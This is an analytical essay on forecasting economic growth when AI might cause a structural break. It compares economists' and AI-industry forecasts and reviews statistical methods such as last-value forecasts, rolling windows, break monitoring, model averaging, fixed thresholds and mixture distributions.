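Automated research adds little to output in the extreme scenario. By 2030 it makes the stock of ideas only 0.6 per cent larger than it would be without AI, because physical tasks still slow research and the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. Most of the extra output not due to TFP comes from a capital stock 56 per cent larger than it would otherwise be. Companies would have to build that extra capital within a few years, and shortages of power, chips and construction workers could stop them.

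Jones also co-wrote the weak-links paper, and both models include bottlenecks. Yet one produces a path on which AI raises output by 4 per cent by 2040, and the other a path on which it raises output by 32 per cent by 2030. Neither path is his forecast, but the difference between them shows how little a model constrains the result until someone chooses the inputs.

Several people on this side of the debate work for AI companies. Anthropic runs the institute that published the scenarios, and Korinek is affiliated with the company, according to Import AI, a newsletter written by an Anthropic co-founder. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said AI could push growth to between 10 and 15 per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu wrote their paper at Epoch AI and later co-founded Mechanize, which Besiroglu runs, according to Alma Mater's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*.

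People at AI companies gain if investors believe in fast growth, but they may also have joined because they already expected AI to transform the economy. Karger's survey suggests that employees expect less growth than their chief executives do. Its AI experts, about half of them from industry, gave the same median forecast for 2025 to 2029 as the economists.

### Anchored or right?

Members of the public in Karger's survey expected growth of 2.4 per cent, and economists expected 2.5. This similarity is suspicious because the public presumably knew much less about growth. The survey prominently displayed the same historical figures to both groups, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have anchored too much on them. They could test this in a future survey by showing the figures to only half of the respondents.

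In August 2026 Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults what AI would be able to do by 2030, how much people would use it and how much time it would save. When they put the median answers into their model, the result was close to the substantial scenario, in which output is 8 per cent higher by 2030 than it would be without AI. That implies average growth of about 3.6 per cent a year from 2025 to 2029, more than a percentage point above the public's direct forecast. The direct forecast came from an earlier survey with different respondents, and the higher figure depends heavily on the model. Still, people may not have connected their beliefs about AI with their growth forecasts.

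The evidence of anchoring is weaker in economists' overall growth forecast than in their forecast for rapid AI. The overall forecast of 2.5 per cent follows from their other answers and is higher than most official projections. The rapid-AI forecast of 3.5 per cent is harder to defend with the history of electricity and computers, because those technologies did not do most of the work that people do. The median economist's 80 per cent range for that scenario, from 1 to 7 per cent, is also narrow for an economy unlike any that has existed.

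The 3.5 per cent has two other possible explanations. The survey asked about average growth in 2025–29 and 2045–49, but rapid AI would arrive around 2030, so a boom could begin and end between those periods. Alternatively, the gains could come after 2049. Economists often say electricity took about 30 years to raise productivity, and the same delay after 2030 would put AI's gains around 2060. Firms had to rebuild their factories to make good use of electric motors, and a similar delay seems likely if people have to reorganise every firm around AI. It seems less likely if AI can do much of the reorganising, as the rapid scenario implies.

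Agreement among economists is weak evidence that their forecasts are right, because they probably share a prior and so would make similar errors. Four of the low estimates also share an input or a method, so together they provide little more evidence than one would. Acemoglu, the Penn Wharton model and an International Monetary Fund study of Europe all assume that firms will automate 23 per cent of exposed tasks, and a European Central Bank study uses Acemoglu's method.

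The same applies to people who work in AI. Many of them know one another, follow the same capability trends and have similar financial interests. Their record of forecasting AI benchmarks is better, though still mixed, but it is little evidence that they can predict how fast hospitals or builders will change.

### Evidence that could separate the two views

Growth figures will distinguish the extreme forecasts from the rest but will be little help in telling the others apart. If yearly growth has a random error of about 1.7 points, as the Congressional Budget Office's range implied, a five-year average has an error of about 0.8 points, which is larger than the half-point gap between the economists and most official forecasters. Growth of 15 per cent would be obvious, but ordinary growth in 2026 is no evidence against a forecast of 15 per cent, because Korinek's three scenarios start from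 the same point in mid-2026 and almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027.

GDP may also miss some of AI's effects. Import AI describes research finding that the AI economy is growing very fast but is hard to see in GDP. If the price of a given amount of AI work falls as quickly as its use rises, spending stays flat even though customers get more for their money, and statisticians have to estimate how much more.

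Investors in AI can lose money if they are wrong, so their spending is some evidence of what they expect. Wachter and Wachter (2026), one of whom works for an investment firm, used data on AI investment to infer that expected long-run growth is about 7 per cent a year, with large risks. But companies have overbuilt before, so heavy investment is better evidence of what investors hope for than of what will happen. Low interest rates are not strong evidence against rapid growth either. People who expect to be much richer usually want to borrow more, which raises rates, but people who also fear large losses want safe assets, which lowers them. Wachter and Wachter calculate that the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point.

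Measures of AI use should be informative sooner. Karger's economists expected AI to assist with 10 per cent of US working hours in 2030, up from about 3 per cent in 2024, and with 24 per cent in the rapid scenario. If AI becomes very capable but its use stays below 10 per cent, slow adoption is holding growth back. If its use passes 24 per cent and productivity still grows by only 2 per cent, bottlenecks are the more likely cause. If productivity growth speeds up as use rises, the economists' forecasts for rapid AI were probably too low.

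Researchers could also look for industries in which AI has taken over almost every task. Under the formula above with a σ of 0.5, going from 50 to 90 per cent automation multiplies output per worker by 25. If output in such industries rises by much less, people are probably still needed for some essential step, or customers don't want that much more of the product. A jump in one industry would show that bottlenecks can be overcome, though it would not prove that the whole economy could do the same.

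The economists' most disputed forecast is about how rapid AI progress would affect growth. It may never be tested, because they see only a 14 per cent chance that AI will reach the rapid scenario by 2030. If it doesn't, growth of 2.5 per cent would show that their overall forecast was good, but it wouldn't show whether they or their critics were right about the effect of rapid progress.

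## Methods that allow for a break

Forecasters have to decide how to allow for a new regime before anyone can know whether it will come. Some methods adapt quickly after a break, and others assign a break a probability in advance. Both usually make forecasts somewhat less accurate while the old regime lasts.

### Forecasting from the latest value

The simplest protection is to predict that next year's value will equal this year's. In the earlier inflation example, the average moved from 2 to 4 per cent, and a forecaster who kept the old average was too low by one percentage point every year. A last-value forecast is also one point too low in the first year after the shift, but its average error then halves every year and disappears once inflation has settled at 4 per cent.

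Clements and Hendry explain why such a crude rule can work. The latest figure comes from the economy as it is now, so it already reflects the new average and any influence that the forecaster's model leaves out, and the forecaster doesn't need to know what changed. But the latest figure also contains the latest random shock, which a last-value forecast wrongly projects into the next year.

Suppose the noise in the example has a variance of σ². Once inflation has settled, the old model's mean squared error is 1 + σ², which is its squared bias plus the noise. The last-value forecast has no bias, but its error variance is a third higher than σ²:

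2σ²/(1 + 0.5) = (4/3)σ²

The last value is therefore more accurate than the old model only if (4/3)σ² is less than 1 + σ², which means that σ² must be below 3. At that limit, inflation's standard deviation around its average is 2 points, the same as the shift. The limit is the same however far ahead the forecast looks. In this model, then, the last value is more accurate if the shift is larger than the standard deviation of the series, but not if it is smaller. If no shift has happened, the last value's one-year RMSE is about 15 per cent higher than the old model's.

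A forecaster can also keep the model and add its latest error to the next forecast, which economists call an intercept correction. This removes the bias too, but the error variance rises to 2σ², so the correction helps only if σ² is below 1. Adding the average of the last four errors instead lowers the variance to 1.25σ², so the correction helps if σ² is below 4. But it removes the whole bias only after four years of errors from the new regime.

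Such corrections rely on errors that persist. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) tests them on averaged forecasts in 5,000 simulated histories, each with a break in how persistent the errors are. The corrections always did worse in the first 12 periods after the break than later. When all the errors became less persistent, correcting the forecasts after the break made them worse.

Martinez, Castle and Hendry (2022), in *Smooth robust multi-horizon forecasts*, reduce the noise by averaging several recent values instead of using only the latest. In the inflation example, averaging the last two values does not change the error variance one year ahead, but cuts it from 2.5σ² to 2.2σ² four years ahead.

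In *Improving Forecasting Accuracy at the OBR*, Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2026) tried this method on UK productivity. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) makes the official forecasts that the UK government uses to check its plans against its borrowing rules. Since 2010 its productivity forecasts have been persistently too high, as if it expected the trend from before the financial crisis to return. Up to the pandemic, a last-value forecast smoothed over two years was substantially more accurate than the OBR's forecasts at horizons beyond about five quarters. With data to 2025, the two perform about equally well up to ten quarters ahead, and the smoothed forecast has a growing advantage after that.

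This is encouraging, but Castle and her co-authors were testing their own method, and UK productivity is a favourable case because its growth slowed and did not recover. On most US economic series, as described earlier, correcting forecasts for their past bias made them worse.

None of these devices can foresee a break. Clements and Hendry write that a last-value rule "closely tracks outcomes after the event". In the inflation example, last-value forecasts made four years ahead have the same average error as the old model's for the first four years after the shift, because all of those forecasts were made before it.

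### How much of the past to use

Another way to adapt is to estimate a model from recent data only. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that keeping some data from before a break can be better than discarding all of it. Old data pull the estimate towards the old average, but they also make it less noisy.

Suppose average inflation shifted three years ago, yearly noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and one year's inflation doesn't affect the next year's. The table shows the mean squared error of the estimated average when the forecaster adds some years from the old regime to the three from the new one.

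| Old years included | After a 1-point shift | After a 2-point shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 2.54 |
| 40 | 0.92 | 3.51 |

After the smaller shift, a forecaster does best to include two years of data from before the break, but after the larger one, including even two years makes the forecast worse. The best window depends on the date and size of the break, and a forecaster rarely knows either.

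*Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) tests a rule that uses the data to choose the window for models that condense many series into a few factors. In simulations with a break or a gradual change, the rule lowered the relative RMSE by at least 0.28, where 1 is the score for using all the data. In simulations with neither, it did about as well as using all the data. The rule may do less well on real series.

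Forecasters of AI capabilities face the same choice when deciding whether to extend METR's trend since 2019 or the faster one since 2024. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, at least, the 2026 results favour the shorter window.

### Watching for a break

A forecaster could instead use all the data until there are signs of a break, and only then change the model. Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013) tested a way of doing this in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*. Each period, the forecaster adds the latest forecast error, scaled by its expected size, to a running total. While the old regime lasts, positive and negative errors mostly cancel out. After a location shift they tend to have the same sign, so the total drifts until it crosses a boundary and the forecaster declares a break.

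The boundary has to allow for repeated testing. If a forecaster ran an independent test every quarter, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87 per cent. A wider boundary prevents most false alarms but makes the forecaster slower to notice a real break.

After an alarm, the forecaster waits five periods to collect enough data for a new model. The forecaster then combines the new model with one that uses all the data, and steadily raises the new model's weight over the next 20 or 60 periods.

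Eklund and colleagues compared this method with several that don't need an alarm. One uses a rolling window of fixed length. Another averages the forecasts from every window that ends with the latest observation. A third, exponential weighting, uses all the data but gives older observations less weight. The table shows results from 500 simulated series in which the constant in the equation either stayed at 0 or shifted to 0.4 or 1.2. Each figure is the RMSE divided by that of a model that weights all the data equally.

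| Method | No shift | Shift of 0.4 | Shift of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, then combining over 20 periods | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Rolling window of 20 periods | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.75 |
| Rolling window of 60 periods | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Average over all windows | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Exponential weighting, slow | 1.04 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Exponential weighting, fast | 1.25 | 1.16 | 0.80 |

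Monitoring is safe but achieves little, because it detects the break late and the new model has little data at first. The short window does best after a large shift but loses 9 per cent in accuracy if there is no shift. Averaging over all windows gains less after a large shift but loses almost no accuracy in a stable series.

Eklund and colleagues also tried the methods on 94 UK series. Averaging over windows lowered the RMSE by an average of 8 per cent in 1992–99 and 10 per cent in 2000–08, while the better version of monitoring lowered it by 2 and 3 per cent. Monitoring was never more than 5 per cent worse than using all the data, whereas a ten-year rolling window was 53 per cent worse for one series.

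The gains were smaller on 97 US series. Averaging over windows raised the RMSE by 3 per cent in 1975–86, then lowered it by 1 per cent in 1986–97 and 5 per cent in 1998–2008. Using the whole sample in hindsight, Eklund and colleagues found breaks in 33 of the UK series but only six of the US ones, so US forecasters had less need to guard against them. For one US series, fast exponential weighting produced an RMSE nearly 16 times that of the model using all the data. These tests used revised data, which forecasters would not have had at the time, and ended in 2008, before the worst of the financial crisis.

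In their review of the wider literature, Giacomini and Rossi also conclude that detecting a break and then re-estimating the model works poorly in practice. The estimated date of the break is often wrong, and its estimated size is imprecise even if the date is right.

### Averaging different models

Forecasters can also average models that respond differently to a break. Suppose the inflation forecaster averages the old model's forecast and the last-value forecast. The average has half the old model's bias, and so a quarter of its squared bias. The table shows the mean squared error of each forecast.

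| Situation | Old model | Last value | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift, noise variance of 1 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.08 |
| After the shift, noise variance of 1 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| After the shift, noise variance of 3 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.50 |

After the shift, the average beats both of its components if the noise variance is between 1 and 9. If there was no shift, its RMSE is only about 4 per cent higher than the old model's. Averaging therefore suits a forecaster who doesn't know whether a break has happened.

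Averaging helps because the two forecasts differ, and it can't remove a bias that every model shares. Clements and Hendry add that including many poor models can dilute the few good ones.

Equal weights have a good record. Giacomini and Rossi report that, among the methods Rossi tested, simple averages of many models typically gave the best forecasts of US inflation and output growth.

### What judgement can add

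People can react to news before it shows up in the figures that a statistical device needs. In August 2011 the Federal Reserve announced that it expected to keep its interest rate exceptionally low until at least mid-2013. Giacomini and Rossi report that the Blue Chip panel of forecasters immediately took this into account, while a standard interest-rate model went on predicting a rise that didn't come.

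Altavilla and colleagues added the panel's forecasts of the three-month rate to the model. This typically improved the model's accuracy by about 30 per cent, and by as much as 52 per cent. But the panel's forecasts of other rates would not have helped. This is good evidence that judgement can help when policymakers announce a change, but much weaker evidence that it helps when nobody does. Judgement can also make forecasts worse. The Bank of England's main model would have made slightly better long-range inflation forecasts without it.

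Scenarios are another way to use judgement. The Bank now relies on them more, on Bernanke's advice, but it is too early to tell whether they make its forecasts more accurate. Forecasters can test scenarios if they state a probability for each. If a forecaster gives each of 50 unrelated scenarios a 14 per cent chance, about seven should happen.

Forecasters can also widen the range around their central forecast. Evaluators can measure whether this helps with the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability density that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so higher is better. The Bank's one-year inflation forecasts had an RMSE of 0.6 points in 2015–19 and 3.7 in 2022–25. Suppose a forecaster publishes a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.6. Doubling it to 1.2 would lower the average log score by about 0.3 in years like 2015–19 but raise it by about 13.6 in years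 like 2022–25. The overall average would rise if more than about one year in 44 were like 2022–25 and the rest were like 2015–19.

That calculation uses the size of errors nobody knew in advance. It also makes wide ranges look especially good, because a normal distribution assigns almost no probability to extreme outcomes. Still, a forecaster who gives a wider range loses little in calm times. The wider range doesn't change the central forecast, though, so it doesn't help someone who has to plan around a single number.

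### Thresholds fixed in advance

Forecasters can also decide beforehand what evidence would change their minds. They choose an indicator and a threshold, and commit to treating a reading above that threshold as a sign of a new regime. This makes it harder to dismiss each surprise as a temporary exception. But raising the threshold to reduce false alarms also delays the warning.

The table shows the trade-off when inflation has an average of 2 per cent and independent yearly noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the regime changes, the average rises to 4 per cent.

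| Alarm if inflation is above | False alarm within ten calm years | Average time to an alarm after a shift |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 95% | 1.3 years |
| 4% | 62% | 2 years |
| 5% | 21% | 4 years |

No threshold gives both quick warnings and few false alarms. A rule certain to catch every break immediately would have to signal a break every year.

The right threshold therefore depends on what each mistake costs. If a false alarm costs c₁, a missed break costs c₀ and the probability of a break is p, sounding the alarm has the lower expected cost when

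p > c₁/(c₀ + c₁)

*Bayesian Indicator-Saturated Regression* (2026) applies a rule of this kind, with an added penalty for being vague about the date of the break. If missing a break is four times as bad as a false alarm, the forecaster should act once the probability of a break passes 20 per cent. At that threshold Omar, the imaginary forecaster who initially put the chance of a break at 1 per cent, would act after four years of inflation at 4 per cent. If both mistakes were equally bad, he would wait for six years.

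It is harder to show that fixed thresholds make forecasts more accurate. The dated predictions in AI 2027, which served a similar purpose, made the forecast easier to grade and revise but did not make the original dates more accurate.

### A mixture forecast for AI and growth

Statistical methods that allow for a break would help little with the modest acceleration that most economists expect from very capable AI. Yearly US growth has a random error of about 1.7 percentage points. If growth in one year is a poor predictor of growth in the next, a last-value forecast beats the old average only after a shift of more than 1.7 points. A rise from 2.3 to 3.5 per cent is too small, so the last-value forecast would be less accurate than the old average even after the rise. If growth rose to 15 per cent, the last-value forecast would work very well from the second year, but the change would already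 be obvious by then.

A forecaster who wants to allow for AI before it appears in the figures can use a mixture, which is a weighted average of the distributions for each possible regime:

f(g) = 0.86 f₀(g) + 0.14 f₁(g)

Here g is average growth over five years, f₀ describes ordinary growth, centred on 2.3 per cent, and f₁ describes growth in the new regime. The new regime gets a weight of 14 per cent, the average probability that economists in Karger's survey gave to rapid AI progress. The table compares a forecaster who thinks the new regime would bring growth of 3.5 per cent with one who thinks it would bring 15 per cent. Both use normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points within each regime.

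| Forecast | New regime brings 3.5% | New regime brings 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean growth | 2.5% | 4.1% |
| Median growth | 2.43% | 2.46% |
| Chance of growth above 5% | 0.5% | 14% |

These two forecasters have very different views of what AI could do to the economy, but their medians differ by only 0.03 points. A median depends on how much probability lies above it, not on how far above. A new regime with a weight well below half can therefore hardly affect the median, whatever growth it would bring. Readers can't tell from a median growth forecast of about 2.5 per cent whether the forecaster expects the new regime to bring a small boom or explosive growth.

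Medians can also make a gradual change of view look sudden. Suppose the second forecaster gradually raises the probability of the new regime from 40 to 60 per cent. The mean forecast rises from 7.4 to 9.9 per cent, but the median jumps from 3.1 to 14.2 per cent.

A panel's median hides disagreement in the same way. If 86 economists forecast growth of 2.3 per cent and 14 forecast 15 per cent, the median is 2.3 per cent.

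Publishing the mean instead would show that the second forecaster takes explosive growth seriously, but 4.1 per cent is a poor description of what that forecaster expects. The mixture gives only about a 4 per cent chance that growth will be within half a point of it. While ordinary growth lasts, the mean will also be 1.8 points too high on average, so the forecaster will seem biased. Publishing the probability of each regime and the growth expected in it, as Karger's survey did, is more informative.

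With separate probabilities, a forecaster can also use a threshold fixed in advance. One candidate is AI use in 24 per cent of working hours, which the economists expected by 2030 if progress was rapid. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60 per cent chance of passing that threshold if the new regime is coming, and a 10 per cent chance if it isn't. Passing it would multiply the odds of the new regime by six and raise its probability from 14 to 49 per cent. Failing to pass it would lower the probability to 7 per cent. For the forecaster who expects growth of 15 per cent in the new regime, the mean would become 8.6 per cent if the threshold is passed and 3.2 per cent if it isn't.

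The 60 and 10 per cent are guesses. With inflation, a forecaster can use decades of calm years and several past surges to estimate how often a threshold gives a false alarm. With transformative AI, there has been no earlier transition from which to estimate either figure. A forecaster who put the threshold's chance of a false alarm at 40 per cent would raise the probability of the new regime only to about 20 per cent.
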